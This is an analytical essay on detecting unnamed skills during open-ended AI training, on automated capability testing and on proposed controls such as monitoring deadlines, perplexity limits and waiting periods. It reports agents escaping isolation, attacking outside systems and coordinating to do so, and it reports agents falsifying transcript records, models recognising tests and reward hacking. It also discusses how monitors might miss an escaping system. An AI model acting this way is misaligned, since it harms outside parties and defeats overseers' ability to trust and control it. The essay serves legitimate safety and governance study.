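The size of a run did play an informal part in OpenAI's response. OpenAI held back its largest RL run while smaller training continued, presumably because it expected the largest run to change a model most. Size was not the only criterion, because on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. When it extended monitoring to more of its work, it chose which models to cover by capability ("Sol capability or higher") and gave no FLOP figure.

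Inference compute was more informative. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so metering each agent's compute might have helped investigators find them. The outage on 4 July was itself a crude sign of unusual activity. But well-behaved agents also need long reasoning for hard tasks, so a meter could only have shown investigators which agents to check.

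### A missed tendency more than a missed skill

A skill is something a model can do, and a tendency is something it is inclined to do. Suppose that each of $N$ agents attempts an attack with probability $q$, and that an attempt succeeds with probability $c$. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack is

$$1 - (1 - qc)^N.$$

With 10,000 agents, $q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, the chance is about 9.5%. If either $q$ or $c$ is ten times larger, the chance rises to 63%. A dangerous-capability test would detect the change in $c$ but not the change in $q$. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so 10,000 is a realistic number.

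OpenAI had anticipated the agents' ability to break into computers. It had listed the danger, was running a test of it, and had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. However, High requires safeguards before release, and in these internal tests the models ran without many of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. The earlier tests had not measured how readily a stuck agent would use its skills outside the task.

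OpenAI has since built a test for this, which places tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model attacks the targets instead of doing its work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. Astra is much better at cyberattack, so a regulator who looked only at capability would rank the two models' risk in the opposite order from one who looked only at this tendency.

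A test can produce a score of zero and still miss rare behaviour. If a model made such an attempt once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks would show nothing about 90% of the time, but about ten of 10,000 agents doing one task each would try it. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident in preparing Astra, so the model may have practised similar situations.

Some of what happened in July looks like an unlisted skill, coordination among agents, which a test of one agent at a time would have missed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concludes that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, though it says the difficulty of some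 milestones is hard to judge.

The tendency was also partly collective. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Others refused, and some tried to prevent the release of private data. An agent that would never start an attack may still join one, so $q$ depends on what the other agents are doing. The formula treats agents as independent, so it probably understates the risk.

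This distinction helps somewhat with open-ended runs, because a tester can check whether a model stays within its limits without naming every skill it might use to break them. The same persistence turned up in a mathematics model, a cybersecurity test and a search task, so one broad alignment test might cover many unfamiliar skills. Such a test would not help with a skill that does damage without breaking any restriction. If a customer asked for a delivery schedule that happened to block a port, a model that stayed within its limits might still provide it.

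### How much of this outsiders have checked

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. The three outside investigators spent six days at the company in July and August and received about 1,300 transcripts. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. They state that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

The investigators confirmed the scale of the attack and much of what the agents did, and gave an independent reading of the agents' motives. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how effective the safeguards were, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained records the agents had falsified. The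 cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

The record is still growing, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which agents at major developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, the experts could also determine whether any of these training runs had generated its own tasks.

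## Automated capability discovery: tests that a model writes

OpenAI's tests found Astra's skill at cyberattacks because people had named that danger years earlier. A developer could look for skills that nobody has named by having an AI model invent new tests throughout the training run.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model, the "scientist", writes tests for another, the "subject". The same model can serve as both.

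### How the search works

The search keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It then goes through these steps thousands of times:

1. The scientist reads a sample of earlier tasks from the archive.
2. It writes a new "task family", which consists of two related tasks, their instructions and a way of scoring the answers. A short program does the scoring where there is one right answer. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-4o acts as judge.
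3. The scientist sees how the subject does on the draft and can revise it up to five times, to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
4. GPT-4o compares the result with the five most similar families in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject makes five attempts. If it succeeds in at least 60% of them, the family counts as a capability. Families that the subject fails also stay in the archive, and both kinds prompt later proposals.

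A family therefore enters the archive because it differs from the others, even if the result surprises nobody. Each of the main experiments ran for 5,000 rounds:

| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Clusters of similar families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

When GPT-4o tested itself, the clusters of tests ranged from recipes and card games to contract drafting and mathematical proofs. The search cost about $450. About 20% of the proposed tests were still passing the novelty check at the end, so the model could still generate new ones.

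Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of language models to check the GPT-4o results. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scoring agreed fairly well with their judgments of GPT-4o's answers, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that the scoring finds, and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on the tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult. The success rate based on human judgments fell steeply as tasks got harder, but the automated rate hardly changed, so the automated scoring was probably accepting wrong answers on hard tasks.

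### Other model-written tests

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini divided the subject into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then wrote, solved and checked 8,529 tasks. The researchers worked through 180 of these by hand. The automated check had accepted 1 of the 8 wrong solutions and rejected 14 of the 172 correct ones.

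Their method also saves money by testing only some capabilities. It places each capability on a map, with similar ones close together, and estimates untested scores from tested neighbours. It then tests whichever capability would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This assumes that related skills have similar scores, which is reasonable for algebra but risky for an open-ended run, where the model may be much better at the skill that matters than at related ones. Afkanpour and colleagues mention a variant that looks for capabilities at which a model excels, which would better suit a search for dangerous ones.

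Anthropic has released two open-source tools that test how a model behaves. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any software tools, and a judge model scores what the tested model does. Bloom generates many scenarios to test for one behaviour chosen by a researcher. Anthropic says it needs faster ways to produce such tests because hand-made ones take a long time to develop and can become obsolete, for instance when they leak into training data.

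Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* relays Anthropic's results for Bloom, which cover four behaviours in 16 frontier models. Anthropic also instructed some models to show particular quirks, and Bloom distinguished them from ordinary models for nine of the ten quirks. For the tenth, the ordinary model behaved in much the same way. Joshua Berkowitz's *How Bloom Is Transforming Automated Behavioral Evaluations for Frontier AI Models* gives a rank correlation of 0.86 between the best judge model and human labels, based on only 40 labelled transcripts.

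Outside researchers have used Petri on released models, including in an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. An open-ended run would need such tools applied to its checkpoints during training.

### What would count as a new skill

Lu and colleagues count a task as new if it is new to the archive. A trigger needs tasks that are new to the model, so a developer would have to give every task to both an earlier checkpoint and the current one. Keeping old tasks makes this easier. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used Bloom to generate scenarios once, 36 of which were valid, and reused them for every model trained. But a fixed set will miss whatever the model learns next, so the search would also have to add new tasks.

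Five attempts per task are too few to compare two checkpoints. If a model solves a task half the time and training changes nothing, it will still appear to go from failing to passing in a quarter of comparisons. If 133 tasks, a tenth of GPT-4o's archive, were like this, the developer would wrongly count about 33 new skills.

A stricter rule could allow 20 attempts, and require at most 2 successes from the old checkpoint and at least 12 from the new one. For a skill that has not changed, the chance of a false detection is

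$$P(X_{\text{old}} \leq 2) \times P(X_{\text{new}} \geq 12),$$

where each $X$ is the number of successes. This is highest when the model solves the task about 35% of the time, and even then it is only about $0.012 \times 0.020 = 0.00024$, or one in 4,000. The rule would still detect a rise from 5% to 80% about 92% of the time. It would miss a skill that grew slowly from one checkpoint to the next, so the developer should also compare each checkpoint with a much older one.

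A correct answer can also come from memory. One success that Lu and colleagues present is a logic puzzle about five neighbours, which they describe as a new variant. The clues in their appendix match the "zebra puzzle", which has circulated since the 1960s. The team had searched the web for each example, so even careful researchers can mistake a memorised answer for a new skill.

### Who would judge the danger

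Lu and colleagues tried to pick out the surprising results automatically but failed. The people they surveyed called about 37% of the tasks surprising, which was too many to be useful. A model asked to predict what people would find surprising flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found interesting. In the end, they chose the examples themselves.

Judging whether a result is dangerous is probably harder than judging whether it is surprising. The port trick would look like a routine logistics puzzle to anyone who did not know how ports work. A developer would need specialists in several fields, and a cheaper first stage to select the results they review.

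*AuditBench* (2026) has a first stage like this. Petri produced about 318 transcripts for each model, a judge model scored how concerning and how bizarre each one was, and the system kept the top 50. This ranking suits an investigator with limited time, but it can't serve as a trigger because it returns 50 transcripts even for a harmless model. A trigger would need a fixed standard, such as whether the skill could plausibly be used to kill many people or cut off an essential service.

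### How many false alarms a developer could tolerate

The error rates from the mathematics check give a rough idea of the workload if a run gains 1,000 new skills a month and one of them is dangerous. A screening model that flags 8.1% of the harmless skills, the rate at which o4-mini rejected correct solutions, and catches seven in eight dangerous ones would produce about 81 false alarms a month. Just over 1% of all alarms would be real. These error rates are probably optimistic, because checking a mathematical solution is easier than recognising a new kind of harm.

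If a specialist needs half a day to review each alarm, two people could handle them all, which a frontier company could easily afford. But if every alarm stopped training for a day, training would hardly ever run. Specialists should therefore review each alarm first, and training should pause only if they confirm a danger. Even then, if they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would cause about ten unnecessary pauses a year. A developer might accept that if each pause lasted a day, but probably not if it lasted two weeks, as OpenAI's did in August.

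### Blind spots and missing skills

A model trained on much the same text as the model it tests may never propose the task that matters. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote tests for GPT-4o, it covered most of the areas in GPT-4o's own tests and added kinds of task that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models to write the tests. This should help, although leading models share so much training data that they could all miss the same task.

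Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's abilities may be very different from a person's, and that a model trained on genetic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people overlook. If so, a model with similar training may be better than a person at thinking of the right test question, which partly favours model-written tests.

A developer could also show the tester what the system has been practising. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tried something similar with Petri by giving the auditor transcripts of the tested model's answers on a related benchmark. Scores for reward hacking (using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks) rose in all four pairs of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

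However, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract. The auditor seems to have gained more from a description of what to look for than from records of the model's behaviour. This is discouraging for skills that nobody can describe. The transcripts had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study. Slater and colleagues still expect well-presented records to help a capable auditor.

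The tester may also be unable to write or grade a task at the subject's level. In one of the successes that Lu and colleagues selected by hand, GPT-4o had to describe an object given three views of it. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object should be 7 units tall, but the side view gives a total height of 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, which fits neither view. The task was impossible and the answer wrong, yet the answer passed both the automated scoring and the researchers' selection.

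Lu and colleagues reply that it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one. This argument is most convincing where software can check the result, as with a program or a break-in on a practice network. For other tasks, the developer could let the newest checkpoint test itself, so that the tester is as skilled as the subject, but the tester would then again share the subject's blind spots. Using both an outside model and the system itself would be better than using either alone.

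Safeguards can also prevent a model from being used as a tester. OpenAI's safeguards flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to write audits of harmful compliance as a possible cybersecurity risk, and Slater and colleagues had to leave those results out of their analysis. A developer could use an internal version without these safeguards, but an outside auditor might not have access to one.

### A large count is not a measure of danger

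GPT-4o produced 1,330 new task families when it tested itself and 1,395 when it tested Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced more than twice as many when it tested GPT-4o as GPT-4o did when it tested itself. The count therefore depends mostly on the model that writes the tests. None of the 25 clusters of tasks from GPT-4o's test of itself is about cyberattacks, weapons or any other danger on the companies' lists.

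A developer could ignore the archive's total and use its entries to decide where to look. It could also have the tester start from harms. There are far fewer ways to hurt many people than there are skills that could contribute to them, so the tester could take a harm such as "interrupt a country's food supply" and try many routes to it, including some that nobody has written down. This would make the tester more likely to find the port trick. The tester would still miss any harm that was not on the list, and the archive of working methods would need strong security.

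### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may hide a skill or behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well frontier models can tell tests from real use, lists several observed cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned, without prompting, about being in an alignment test. OpenAI's o3 learned to reason about the test itself from RL that aimed only to improve capabilities. An open-ended run could presumably produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

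One reply is to make the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries this for Petri by using more computation on each scenario and the kind of scaffold a model has in real use. Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on. In the two pairs where Grok 4.5 was the auditor, the judges' realism ratings for the reward-hacking tests rose by more than a point, but the average reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. The tested models may cheat less in realistic settings, or the codebase may have left the auditor less freedom to set up a tempting situation, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

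Open-ended runs allow a better test of skill than ordinary testing does, because a discovery task mixed in with the system's self-generated tasks would look like normal practice, where the model has been trained to do its best. The developer would have to leave these tasks out of the weight updates to avoid training the model on the test. Mixing in tests helps much less with measuring tendencies, because a model may behave well during practice and differently elsewhere. A model that fails a test may also still have the skill, so the results set only a lower bound on its ability.

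### Oversight that evolves with the system

Sheth and colleagues go further and propose specialised overseers, possibly open-ended themselves, that develop alongside the main system and learn to assess new kinds of output. Benchmarks would change as the system's abilities changed, and red-teaming would examine the whole process instead of one version of the model. Because nobody could check every output, simple monitors would screen them all and pass the worrying ones to more capable and more expensive supervisors.

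Sheth and colleagues offer these as research directions and report no experiments. Researchers have tried some of the parts. Lu and colleagues built a tester that adapts its tasks to the subject model, but the subject's weights did not change during the search. POET's courses changed along with its walkers, but their purpose was to train the walkers. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai et al. (2026) developed tasks and language models together and report that the range of skills grew over time. This work also aimed to build models, and no overseer was looking for danger.

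Methods for finding a model's limits are very similar to methods for extending them. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could train on the tasks their search discovers. A developer with a steady supply of new, automatically scored problems would be tempted to do this, but a task is much less useful as a test once the model has practised it. Co-evolving oversight would therefore need a separate archive of tasks that the training run could not access.

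A small experiment could show whether the approach works. Researchers could repeat a run like Absolute Zero, secretly add practice tasks that teach one unusual but harmless skill, and have an overseer search each checkpoint without knowing what the skill is. Bloom's test with planted quirks was similar, but its models were not learning and the testers had told Bloom which behaviour to look for. The experiment would measure how often the overseer found the skill, how many training steps after the model learned it, and how many false alarms the overseer raised first.

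## Proposals to set conditions on the training run itself

Finding an unexpected skill during training helps only if somebody has to act on it. In the second half of 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed conditions that a developer would have to meet before starting a run, continuing it, or using the resulting model to build another. OpenAI already applies some of these to its own work, but others would need an agreement between companies or an act of Congress.

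| Proposal | What would set it off | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | A model moving to the next stage of development | OpenAI, under a board committee | In use |
| Monitoring deadline | A serious alert that staff cannot dismiss in 30 minutes | OpenAI's staff | In use |
| Perplexity limit | A score below an agreed level, read alongside other evaluations | The developers, by agreement | No limit chosen |
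| Waiting period | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic now, the law later | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 proposed for everyone |
| Power to block training | Capabilities that outrun safeguards | Government | Proposed |

### A safety case for a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI now also uses them for training, while the system is still changing.

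OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review, and the company has to judge that its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so its safety argument relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Evidence of good behaviour matters more as the model gains access to real systems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

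An open-ended run could stay in the research stage for months while the system's skills changed, so a review between stages might come too late. The assumptions in the safety case are more useful conditions. In the September run, OpenAI's argument depended on agents staying off the live internet, and it no longer held once one reached it. Writing down that assumption did not require predicting how an agent would break it. A developer could add other assumptions, such as that reviewers have read examples of every kind of task the system is setting itself, and stop the run when any of them fails.

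OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. For example, if the isolation fails in 1% of weeks and the monitors independently miss 5% of escapes, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05% a week, or about 2.6% a year. But the two failures may not be independent, because a system that has learned to escape may also have learned to hide from the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the yearly chance rises to about 23%. A safety case that was sound at the start of a run could therefore become wrong as the system learns, even if the safeguards stay the same.

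The obvious objection is that OpenAI writes the argument, judges it and benefits if it passes. OpenAI has so far responded by letting outside assessors examine the evidence, but they cannot stop a run.

### Monitoring with a deadline

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

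The new rule makes doubt a reason to stop, which it was not before the Hugging Face attack. It applies to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the September run, the system detected the breach quickly, but staff were slow to end the run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff ended the run about two and a half hours after that, which is roughly five times as long as the rule seems to allow.

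OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new system. According to Business Today, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have come before the break-in, though this test was also done in hindsight.

Monitoring would respond to an open-ended run whenever the system broke a limit, even if it did so using a skill nobody had named. It would not respond to the port trick if the system only practised on simulated supply chains, because every step would be part of its assigned work.

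The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute that it covers. Take the 30-billion-parameter model from the discussion of legal thresholds. By the time its total reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP, it has spent about $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP generating 82 trillion tokens. Monitoring them all would add

$$0.2 \times 4.9 \times 10^{24} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about a tenth of everything spent on the model so far. The cost depends on how much a system writes, not on how much it learns from, so it is highest for the selective systems that a narrow compute count treats most leniently.

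Interruptions may burden a company more than the computation that monitoring requires. If 10,000 agents each finish one session an hour and the monitors wrongly raise a serious alert in one session out of 20,000, staff will face 12 false alarms a day. If the run must stop whenever an alert is not cleared within half an hour, and staff miss that deadline for one false alarm in ten, the run will stop more than once a day on average. The company will then be tempted to count fewer alerts as serious.

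Small developers have a different problem, which is access to a model's internal activity. The Darwin Gödel Machine used models that belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only those companies could have inspected that activity. An extra 20% on the project's 22,000 dollars would have been at most 4,400 dollars, which many laboratories could afford.

### Perplexity limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to cross a certain level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits would not require developers to name a specific danger.

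Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the text has $n$ tokens and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually appears at position $i$, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, the figure that OpenAI publishes. Suppose that a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplied together, these come to 0.04, so

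$$L = -\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 0.04 \approx 0.80, \qquad e^{0.80} \approx 2.24.$$

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A perplexity limit is attractive mainly because it could require caution before anyone had written a threat model for such abilities. Unlike a compute threshold, it would also reflect improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who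 prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

A perplexity limit could catch one kind of open-ended system, in which AI agents invent better ways to pretrain models. If they did this for months, the next model they trained would have lower perplexity, even if it used little compute and few people were involved. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of such advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The limit would miss most of the open-ended systems described so far because they learn after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of text it did not write. The model has no chance to work through a problem, use a tool or try again, which are the things that RL and scaffolds improve. Absolute Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine both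 produced large gains, but their base models had the same perplexity afterwards. Measuring the model again after RL would not solve this, since its perplexity could rise as it moved away from imitating ordinary text.

thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training done after pretraining, which is the stage that perplexity measures.

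Comparisons between companies are difficult too. Another model might give the same four-token text the same total probability, 0.04, but divide it into three longer tokens. Its log-perplexity would be 1.07 instead of 0.80, although it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. If the text is 16 bytes long, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies would need a common data set that none of them had trained on.

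Deciding how far apart to set successive limits is also hard. Some of the uncertainty in a text is impossible to remove, and nobody knows how much. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value were 0.3, but half of it if that value were 0.6. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible value, so the steps between equally spaced limits could become more dangerous over time.

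On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that monitors can reliably detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions (monitorability).

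Monitorability is the more promising condition for open-ended training, because a developer can measure it on the model that is learning. If self-generated practice made the system's reasoning harder to follow, the developer would have a reason to stop training even without knowing what the system had learned. But the proposal makes monitorability a condition for passing a threshold. If perplexity alone set that threshold, a run that never changed the model's perplexity would never have to meet the condition.

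Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They argue for a common standard because, without one, a careful developer that stops alone is at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it could not tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage, but only among the companies that joined.

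### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes putting more of these conditions into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a requirement to pace development.

The speed limit could be a waiting period after training, during which a developer would be barred from using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. He says even the shorter period prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

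A wait of $w$ days delays progress by less than $w$ days, because the previous model can carry on with the research. If the new model would do this research $k$ times as fast, the old one spends $w$ days on work that the new one could have finished in $w/k$. The delay is therefore

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

With $k = 2$, a 14-day wait loses seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days loses 30 to 45. With $k = 1.1$, the 14-day wait loses little more than one day. The time lost is therefore small when the new model is only slightly better, and greatest when testers have the most reason to examine it.

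Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei recommends for the law would add 12 to 18 months.

OpenAI had a first warning about Astra after a few days of tests and confirmation almost four weeks later. A 14-day wait would have covered only the first warning. A 60-day wait would have covered both and left about a month to improve the safeguards.

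An open-ended run has no clear point at which the wait would begin. Before training ends, each version of the system is already helping to build the next by setting its training tasks, possibly only minutes ahead. If the rule applied to every update, Absolute Zero's 500 training steps would have taken 19 years. A regulator could instead require a two-week freeze every quarter, about 15% of the run's time, so that testers could examine a system that was not changing.

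Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself which work qualifies. That decision would be harder if a system generated its own tasks. For example, a system that practised finding software flaws would be learning both to defend networks and to attack them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot currently check whether Anthropic keeps to its waiting period. They also cannot verify its decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, but accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

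Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first trial with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

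1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims could form part of a safety case for an open-ended run. The first would be the hardest to support, because the system writes new tasks every day and any of them might reward cheating. Apollo could examine a sample of the tasks and the interventions people made. But the claims are about tendencies, so a model could satisfy all four and still have learned the port trick.

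thezvi welcomes the trial but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Companies do have trade secrets to protect, and a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld confirmation knows more than one who sees only the company's account. But the evaluators can only describe a problem, and the decision to stop stays with the company.

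### The power to block training

Amodei's fifth principle would create a legal power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. Risk assessments would cover internal training as well as release, and government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests.

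This is the most relevant of Amodei's proposals for an open-ended run, because the duty could begin before the company planned to release anything. But it would still depend on capability limits, so somebody would have to measure the right skill. Blocking a run would also require comparing capability with safety, and nobody has a common scale for the two. A regulator could avoid that comparison by blocking the run unless the company provided specific evidence, such as a current safety case and a monitoring system that had passed a recent test.

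Anthropic has been promoting a narrower bill in Congress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a registered evaluator would have 72 hours to report a danger to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to convince a federal judge to halt the release. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and threaten a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The port trick could easily cause that much harm, but it fits none of the three categories.

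The procedure would also be slow. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false, whereas the evaluator's report alone could take 72 hours, before any hearing. Going to court protects companies from arbitrary orders and makes sense for decisions about releasing a finished model. But a run that was attacking other computers would need an immediate temporary stop, with the hearing afterwards.

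Public bodies may lack the expertise to use such powers well. Private evaluators could supply it, but the bill allows the companies to pay them, provided that the payment does not affect their independence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but suspects that an unwilling company could easily game a legal requirement. He also thinks the mandatory tests need real consequences. Embedded evaluators could make gaming harder, since they would see more than the company chose to put in its report.

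An American law would not bind developers abroad. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead, and give American companies time to be careful, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and ending remote access from China to data centres. These measures might slow a rival's largest training runs, but export controls would have little effect on a self-play run as small as Absolute Zero's because it would need so few chips.

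Others think blocking individual runs does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build such systems first and because he believes companies can build them safely.

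### Rules that depend on the developer's size

A law can also apply to particular companies and cover all their work, which could suit open-ended training well. If a large company had to assess every run in which a model set its own tasks, the duty would apply whether the run added 0.04% to the model's compute or doubled it, and nobody would need to measure the run before the duty began.

Existing rules based on developer size narrow the reach of a compute threshold rather than replace it. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's compute threshold.

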